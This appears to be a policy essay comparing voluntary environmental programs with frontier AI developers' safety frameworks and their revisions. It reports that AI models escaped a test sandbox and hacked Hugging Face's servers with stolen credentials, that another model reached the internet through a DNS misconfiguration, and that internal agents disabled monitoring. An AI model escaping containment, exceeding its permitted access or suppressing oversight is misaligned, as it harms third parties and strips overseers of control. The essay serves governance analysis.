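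Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments are a normal first stage of regulation. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and regulators later wrote many of those practices into law. Similarly, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits AI safety frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks may therefore have mattered even if they changed little at the companies that wrote them.

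### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked how well all 16 signatories had kept their commitments to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

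| Group | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Signed in July 2023 (7 companies) | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 (8 companies) | 44.6% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum (6 companies) | 74.4% |
| Other companies (10) | 40.7% |

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 percent, and Apple had the lowest, 13.3 percent.

Early signatories did better, as early joiners did in 33/50 and Climate Challenge, but it's hard to say why. Six of the seven were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and they may have scored higher because they had more models to test and more people to write reports. Some later signatories barely develop models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that commitments such as protecting model weights suit them poorly. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the average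 for the late group, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of signing early.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The higher figure can't be right, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent, so the average could be at most 20.8 percent.

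A low score here may also reflect secrecy. Companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. Some high scores are just as uninformative. The average for watermarking (marking content as AI-generated) was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that make no images or audio got full credit. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9 percent.

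The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies would probably do that anyway to attract customers. OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, months before it made any commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they did differently because of a commitment, which would help if the companies answered honestly.

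### What the current frameworks contain

A framework sets capability thresholds. The developer picks a dangerous ability, such as helping amateurs make a biological weapon, and decides what level of it would require more safeguards. It then tests how close new models are to that level and adds the safeguards when a model reaches it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds:

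- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** A model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon that might do as much harm as COVID-19.
- **Misaligned AI in important roles.** People rely heavily on an AI system that could plausibly commit sabotage, for example by corrupting the training of its successors.
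- **Automated research.** AI could do the work of large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed it up.

The last threshold is the hardest to define, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, training becomes nine times as effective, so doubling the pace would require an 81-fold improvement in one year.

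This definition is demanding because, under the July revision, AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, kept the overall pace from rising. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue on trend instead of accelerating. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but Anthropic could rely very heavily on AI to do its research before the strictest part of its policy applied.

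Anthropic describes the safeguards for the first threshold in some detail. They include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), controls on who can bypass the classifiers, and rewards for people who find weaknesses. For later thresholds, it mostly describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, saying that a fixed list of controls would be too rigid.

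OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch considered this version clearly better than the previous one but "totally inadequate", especially against misaligned models. One complaint was that OpenAI generally didn't specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked.

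Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure, with what it calls Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale.

### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

The companies make the final decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approve a Risk Report every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, receive the report afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

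According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself assesses whether a model has crossed that threshold. It would have to choose reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and they could publish their criticisms. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it has to approve the choice of reviewers.

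About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like Responsible Care's auditors, this reviewer checks procedures but not results.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026.

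Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances, but it isn't obliged to.

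Neither promise covers what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies have similar models and some are careless. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while careless companies went ahead, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Lenox saw the same competitive problem in polluting industries.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, also blames competition for leaving Anthropic "no choice". But Anthropic writes in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Some people will see this as honesty about a promise Anthropic would probably have broken. The promise may still have been useful, because it signaled to competitors and governments that at least one leading developer was prepared to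 stop.

Anthropic's previous policy required it to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own if that model could fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but it admitted on its policy updates page (2026) that ruling this out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that has no threshold for entry-level research. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding the requirement, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and the new threshold for misaligned AI partly overlaps with the old one.

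Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and reported four shortfalls. Its latest tests were three days late, for example, and some had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. It judged that none of the shortfalls had made its models noticeably less safe. Few companies volunteer such details, but Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped a required safety margin that it didn't know how to measure. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

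Not every revision has weakened the policy. One gave the trust new powers over external review. Anthropic also now publishes regular Risk Reports and a list of safety goals, though it calls the goals public targets rather than "hard commitments".

### Retreats and delays at other developers

Earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. Thomas reports that OpenAI also responded to competition by spending less time testing models before release.

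*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Other developers have published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. A late report can still inform the public, but it doesn't give people outside the company a chance to object before the release.

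In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed this commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, according to Wildeford. The change may have been justified, but it shows how easily a company can drop a promise when there is no penalty for doing so.

### The break-ins and the pauses that followed

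In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks with reduced safeguards. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The models escaped and, though nobody had told them to, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

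OpenAI's framework covered both cyberattacks and misaligned models and had been in force for more than a year, but it did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or use in which a model had tools.

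The same month, OpenAI found evidence that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company announced substantial restrictions over the following months.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Its models broke into Hugging Face | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored uses one at a time |
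| August 7 | It decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities | Monitored all use of Astra with tools and kept many research tasks on hold until they met stricter security rules |
| By August 18 | No new incident announced | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| September | It began releasing Astra | Limited the most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers |
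| September 20 | A model in training got limited internet access | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
| By November 18 | No single incident named | Held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November statement. According to the report, the model in the September incident used a configuration error in DNS, the internet's address system.

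OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run, and it reports "great cost and delays" to its research from these restrictions. These are its own figures, and after an embarrassing incident it has an incentive to publicize how much it spends on safety. Still, holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs is expensive, and critics of voluntary programs expect companies not to do it.

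It is harder to say how much of this was compliance with the framework. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down in August. The Critical threshold existed long before the break-in, and the framework called for safeguards during the development of a model that reached it, so OpenAI might have restricted Astra even without the break-in. But OpenAI seems to have been reacting to incidents when it stopped running models in its research clusters immediately after the break-in and when it stopped training again after the September incident.

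OpenAI then began to change its rules, announcing in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. OpenAI said it was still working toward this standard. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to public release. It had also cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

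Anthropic slowed down as well. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. On August 31 it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic decided this independently of any safety incidents. If so, the six-week delay is the best example of a costly precaution that no incident prompted. But only Anthropic knows its reasons, and the decision came after several months of break-ins across the industry.

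### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He argues that OpenAI's poorly secured testing is a public nuisance and that its safety assurances were deceptive, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he described the attack as one of 80 known incidents and blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety.

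OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. Bonta takes a less favorable view of those safeguards in the complaint, citing OpenAI's own report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

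The court has not ruled on any of this. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices. According to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations.

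The case could make it legally risky for a company to break a published safety promise, even one that no law required, if companies can be liable for deceiving the public about their safety practices. Wildeford notes that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that becomes common can also turn into a legal standard. Companies might respond by keeping their promises more carefully, or by making vaguer ones.

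### Which duties are now law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and a violation can cost them up to $1 million. The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has its own law, SB 315.

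California's law lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. The state can punish a company for ignoring its framework, but the law doesn't set a level of danger at which the company must stop training. A company can weaken a promise and still obey the law, provided it updates its framework. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so some promises in the policy may have no legal force even in California.

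Promises to pause, and most promises to let outsiders examine a company's models, remain voluntary. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable.

The accord has already had some visible results. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. The evaluators will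 get access to some of the same code, data and unfinished models as OpenAI's researchers, which is much more access than auditors had in most voluntary environmental programs.

In the statement ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the work also supports its commitments under the accord, but ITPro writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. Pressure may well have played a part, since OpenAI announced the agreements within days of California's lawsuit. But OpenAI must have started negotiating them earlier, and it had worked with outside evaluators for years.

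### Proposals for common limits

On November 30, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improve. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented legislative proposals on the pace of development. Both companies have paused voluntarily and asked for rules that would make others do the same.

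OpenAI did not say who would enforce its limits or what governments would do. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published perplexity results for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

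## What the environmental results predict for frontier AI safety frameworks

The environmental studies suggest four predictions about frontier AI developers. Developers that sign up late will do less than those that sign up early. Developers will keep commitments that are easy to meet and loosen those that are hard to meet. Any benefit will come early and then level off. Developers will keep their commitments more reliably where outsiders can check them or a law is likely soon.

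The AI record best fits the prediction about late signers and partly contradicts the one about costly commitments. Much of that record existed before anyone made these predictions, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

### Late signers do less

In Climate Challenge, only the utilities that signed early seem to have improved, and Bi and Khanna found the same pattern among plants in 33/50. If AI developers behave the same way, those that signed the White House commitments late have probably done less to keep them than early signers.

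Earlier signers scored higher, at least according to Wang and colleagues. The companies that signed in July 2023 outscored those that signed that September by 24 points on average, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest. Apple had only five months before the scoring period ended, which may explain its low score. The other two groups each had more than 15 months, so the July group's two-month head start probably explains little of the gap between them.

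Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be self-selection rather than free-riding. A company that trains few models has little reason to hire people to attack them before release, even if it takes its promises seriously.

The Frontier Model Forum further complicates the comparison. Its four founding members scored between 73.3 and 83.3 percent, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, scored 66.7 percent each. All six signed the White House commitments on the same day. Membership may have raised scores, since the forum publishes technical reports that help its members carry out such commitments, or the companies that founded the forum may already have been the most committed.

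Early adopters of safety frameworks don't have as good a record. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the three developers that had published relatively detailed frameworks by then. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their frameworks, and Google has published a model card late. These companies had also promised more than others, so they had more to withdraw. The prediction held for the White House commitments, though perhaps not because of free-riding, and remains unproven for the frameworks.

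### Cheap commitments survive and costly ones loosen

Ski areas that joined Sustainable Slopes did better than others only at conserving water and energy, which also saves money. If this result carries over to AI, developers will keep the promises that cost them little and weaken the rest.

Wang and colleagues' scores partly fit this. All 16 companies reported what their models could do and got credit for joining a forum to share information, though membership in a government-run consortium was enough to earn that credit. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic described a program for detecting insider threats.

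But companies also scored badly on some cheap commitments. Eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although a large company can easily afford such rewards. No company got credit for helping the public understand AI, which costs little. Perhaps some companies worried more about inviting criticism than about the money. The commitment to public understanding was also vague enough that companies may not have known what would satisfy it.

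Most of the promises that developers later weakened were costly to keep. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and narrowed its security standard, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work. Until the summer of 2026, the prediction looked fairly accurate.

Then OpenAI and Anthropic accepted expensive pauses and delays. This contradicts the idea that developers won't pay for safety unless the law makes them, but it contradicts the narrower prediction about commitments less clearly, because the companies had not specifically promised most of these pauses. They took these precautions after the break-ins, having earlier dropped promises that would have been expensive to keep.

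### Early gains that level off

Innes and Sam estimated that most of 33/50's effect came in its first year, and Responsible Care may have reduced accidents mainly in its early years. But metal finishers in the Strategic Goals Program made more progress later.

Nobody can test this prediction properly for AI yet, because Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, on evidence up to the end of 2024. They published the reasons for every score, so other researchers could repeat the scoring every year. Yearly scores would at least show whether public compliance was still improving.

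The conclusion drawn from the available evidence depends heavily on the end date chosen. Anthropic loosened several rules between 2024 and early 2026, which suggests that its early effort was fading. But the most expensive safeguards at any developer came in the summer and fall of 2026, about three years after the first framework.

Leveling off would also be more dangerous in AI than in 33/50. A factory that replaces a toxic solvent keeps the benefit for years, but an AI developer has to test and protect every new model. Safeguards that were good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one, so the risk can grow even if the developer's effort stays constant.

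The chemical industry had a milder version of this problem. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study of lessons for AI standards, reports that the industry let Responsible Care go stale in the late 1990s, then held strategic reviews in 2002 and 2009. A seven-year gap between reviews would be far too long for AI.

### Outside checks and nearby laws

This prediction has the broadest support in the environmental studies, from ISO 14001's audits, the threatened wastewater rule for metal finishers, and the fees and penalties in state programs. The main evidence against it is Responsible Care's certification.

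Wang and colleagues' results seem to fit this prediction. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which outsiders can't inspect. Companies that make images or audio scored much higher on marking content as AI-generated, which outsiders can often check. But companies got points only for what they documented publicly, so low scores on commitments that outsiders can't check are weak evidence that companies broke them.

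The timing of new laws doesn't clearly support the prediction either. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months later. Anthropic blamed competition, and there is no sign that the law was the reason. But a law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The air standards that companies in 33/50 expected would instead have applied to the pollution itself, so a company couldn't have avoided them by choosing a weaker goal.

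OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators will be a better test, but they are too new to show whether OpenAI keeps its commitments more reliably when others are watching. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, considers three methods of verification unworkable under pure self-regulation because each needs a trusted third party. As the study acknowledges, this is partly a matter of definition, since an industry that set up independent auditors would no longer count as purely self-regulating. The prediction is plausible for AI but has not been fairly tested.

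### How the settings compare

How much weight these predictions deserve depends on how similar the settings are.

| | 33/50 | Climate Leaders | Sustainable Slopes | Frontier AI safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Number of firms** | 1,294 | 181 in all | More than 200 today | 16 promised frameworks in Seoul |
| **Can anyone measure the harm?** | Yes, in pounds released | Yes, in tons of greenhouse gas | Partly; damage to habitat is hard to measure | Incidents, yes; the risk of a catastrophe, hardly |
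| **Mandatory data** | Toxics Release Inventory | None until 2010 | None on members' overall performance | Published frameworks and reports of serious incidents in California |
| **Outside checks** | None on members' plans | By the EPA or an outside verifier | None | Some, mostly by evaluators the developer chooses |
| **Sanctions** | None | Removal possible, but unused by late 2005 | None | Up to $1 million for a violation in California; usually none for dropping a promise |
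| **Regulatory threat** | Strong | Weak | Strong for expansion, weak for energy and waste | Some laws in force, stricter ones uncertain |
| **Cost of compliance** | Varied, because companies set their own goals | Varied; some cuts paid for themselves | Low for signing | High when it means delaying a model |

The AI frameworks most resemble 33/50 in the threat of regulation and Sustainable Slopes in how hard the harm is to measure. No environmental program in the table asked a member to hold back its most valuable product.

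### Why the comparison may be too gloomy

Frontier AI has very few developers, and many people watch them. By comparison, the EPA estimated that its voluntary programs had about 11,000 partners in 2002, according to *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*. Thomas expects that a regulatory body for AI would have perhaps a dozen members. He contrasts this with finance, where a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of firms.

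This advantage applies mainly to what developers do in public. Journalists can see when a model is released without a model card, but they can't see how well a company isolates a training run. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself was not monitoring every run in which its models had tools. Thomas also points out that when an industry has few members, each one has more political influence.

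Developers also have a selfish reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because it could ruin the company that caused it, whereas a factory's routine pollution mostly harms other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry and bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which investment and public trust collapse.

That argument also gives a developer a reason to be careless, because it keeps the profit from cutting corners while its competitors share the loss. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may therefore give the worst disasters too little weight.

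Employees may push developers to be more careful. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, which gives them more bargaining power than most workers. Protests at Google led to its 2018 promise about weapons, but Wildeford writes that employees later lost their jobs for protesting a contract with Israel. Thomas cites several prominent resignations over safety as a sign that competition is winning. A researcher who resigns may draw attention to a problem but can no longer argue against risky decisions from inside the company.

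Finally, a voluntary framework can become law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models but could build the infrastructure for formal rules. California's SB 53 has since built on the developers' frameworks. Similarly, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the chemical industry's trade association adopted a Security Code that sorted plants by risk and required an assessment of each site's weaknesses. According to von Knebel, the code paved the way for federal anti-terrorism standards that included both practices.

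Most evaluations of environmental programs would miss a benefit like this because they compare members with non-members. If a program leads to a law that applies to everyone, the difference between the two groups may even disappear. But companies that help write rules don't always want strict ones. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) notes that industries have an incentive to regulate themselves to shape public rules they consider inevitable.

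### Why the comparison may be too hopeful

AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Developers choose their own danger thresholds and run most of their own tests, so researchers can't compare developers' results the way they compared companies' releases under the 33/50 program. Reports of serious incidents will help, but they cover only failures that have already happened and been noticed.

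A missing safeguard against a rare catastrophe may have no visible effect for years. Suppose a developer with good safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a developer that neglects them has a 1 in 100 chance. The first has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the second has a 90 percent chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that a developer has good safeguards.

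Researchers had hundreds of serious accidents at chemical plants to study, but their estimates of Responsible Care's effect were still very imprecise. Nobody can wait for hundreds of AI catastrophes before judging whether safety frameworks work. Smaller failures can provide some warning, as the break-ins of 2026 did, but a developer that handles them well may still be unprepared for a large one. Wildeford compares these warnings to the signs of stress that dams usually show before they collapse. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but an AI disaster might not leave people a chance to learn from it.

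Competition may also be more intense in AI than it was among most members of the environmental programs. Askell and colleagues use a simple game to show how this affects safety. Two developers each decide whether to be careful. One of them does better by being careful if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the other developer is careful. The payoffs are *a* if both are careful, *b* if only this developer is, *c* if only the other one is, and *d* if neither is.

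Suppose that *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. The developer should then be careful only if it thinks the chance that its competitor will be careful is more than two-thirds. If a law takes 2 points away from any careless developer, *c* falls to 6 and *d* to 2, and the threshold falls to one-third. A fairly modest penalty can therefore make it worthwhile for a developer to be careful even if it thinks its competitor probably won't be.

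Trust becomes harder to maintain as the number of competitors grows. If a developer has five competitors and thinks each is 90 percent likely to be careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 59 percent, assuming they decide independently. If one careless competitor is enough to remove the benefit of being careful, the developer would stop being careful even though it trusts each of the others. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards, which applies only if all of them have strong ones, follows similar reasoning.

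The game assumes that being first is valuable and that companies care only about their own payoffs. Askell and colleagues don't believe the second assumption and present their analysis as a pessimistic case. Real companies also interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against those that break it.

### What AI writers take from other industries

A few writers on AI use the environmental research directly. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, cite two studies of Responsible Care, one by King and Lenox and a later one by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. They suggest that the nuclear industry's INPO did better than Responsible Care because a government regulator could monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

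Von Knebel quotes the findings of the same two studies. He still thinks Responsible Care's history gives some reason for hope, because it shows that an industry can begin with weak standards and strengthen them later. The evidence for this is thin, because the stricter rules had no discernible effect on emissions, as he acknowledges in a footnote. He also warns that weak AI standards could create a false sense of security, and he suggests concentrating on the few most influential developers instead of recruiting everyone.

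*Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* (Coglianese, 2020) examines ISO 14001, sustainable forest certification and the LEED standard for energy-efficient buildings, and concludes that voluntary standards can be quite limited in what they achieve. It appeared in a special issue on lessons for AI, according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021).

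These writers rely on Responsible Care and certification schemes, while 33/50 and Sustainable Slopes seem to get much less attention in the AI literature. That is unfortunate because the first AI frameworks, unlike Responsible Care, did not follow a disaster.

Others prefer to learn from industries with better safety records. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and make recommendations for the Frontier Model Forum and national regulators. They argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety by using the developers' own expertise. But because they chose two industries in which such initiatives had been key to improving safety, their cases can show how a good program works, not how often voluntary programs succeed. The environmental studies are better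 evidence of how often they succeed because they include many programs that achieved little.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews ideas that other writers have borrowed from nuclear power. One proposal would require developers to show that their risks are below a set threshold before they go ahead. Others would make developers carry insurance or decide in advance which events they must report. The review describes this work as quite optimistic about adapting proven rules to AI.

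Thomas proposes giving the industry's self-regulation legal force. His model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large AI developer to join a body like FINRA. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body, and its board would include company representatives and independent directors. Minor rule changes could take effect immediately, and the agency could reverse them later. If a developer released a model without the required tests, the body could fine the developer or suspend the model.

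This would fix several weaknesses of the environmental programs. Mandatory membership would prevent free-riding by companies that stay outside and would remove self-selection, and members that broke the rules would face a real penalty. But these changes mean the body would no longer be a voluntary program, so the results of 33/50 or Sustainable Slopes are little evidence of how well it would work. The industry could also gain control of the body, a risk Thomas acknowledges but thinks the agency could manage. Finance also doesn't show that such a body can be created before a crisis, since Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929.

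*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes making developers buy insurance, so that the insurer becomes a central body for self-regulation. It responds to the claim about disasters by arguing that the nuclear industry's rules were a reaction to events, but AI developers have no reason to wait. Thomas is skeptical of relying on insurers. He points out that private insurers cover a nuclear plant for only $500 million, while a commercial aircraft is insured for at least $750 million.

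A program might also stay voluntary but punish members that break their commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) mathematically models a short race between developers. In the model, punishing all risk-taking can do harm, whereas voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes as long as someone punishes developers that break them. In practice, members and their associations may be as reluctant to punish violators as Responsible Care was to expel companies.

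*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits developers with spending more on safety than any law required, but rates their voluntary commitments as failing four of six measures of good governance, partly because no institution can force a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. California is now asking a court to order changes at OpenAI, so that judgment may soon need revising.

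### Whether the accident has already happened

These predictions all come from programs that began without a disaster, and it is debatable whether frontier AI is still in that position. The 2026 break-ins caused no known deaths, and nothing like the biological attacks described in the frameworks has happened, so by that standard AI has not had a disaster like Bhopal. But Three Mile Island caused no known deaths either, and Rees credits it with transforming the nuclear industry. The break-ins led to long pauses, a lawsuit by California, and calls from OpenAI and Anthropic for common rules.

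If AI has not yet had a disaster, the results of the environmental programs launched without one apply, and we should expect modest benefits from safety frameworks. But the pauses would then be strong evidence against the claim that self-regulation needs a disaster, because two companies made large sacrifices without one.

If the break-ins count as an accident, the pauses support the claim, and the better precedents are Responsible Care and INPO. Responsible Care probably did more to prevent accidents like the one at Bhopal than to reduce routine pollution. By analogy, AI developers would get better at containing their models but not necessarily at preventing other dangers, and some of the improvement might fade. So far, OpenAI's new measures for isolating and monitoring its models fit the prediction about containment.

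People may choose whichever answer suits their theory. Someone who believes industries need a disaster can call the break-ins a disaster because developers reacted strongly, but would have called them minor if developers had ignored them. A fair test has to classify the break-ins by something other than how developers responded.

A researcher could use Barnett and King's method, which tracks other companies' share prices after an accident, to check whether the Hugging Face attack hurt other AI developers' shares. This would work only for publicly traded companies, and some of those, such as Google and Microsoft, earn most of their money outside AI.

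The answer may also depend on the danger. In the break-ins, models escaped their test environments and attacked other companies, so developers have arguably had their first accident in cybersecurity and containment. They have had no comparable accident with biological weapons, so the programs that began without a disaster are probably still the better guide for safeguards against those weapons.
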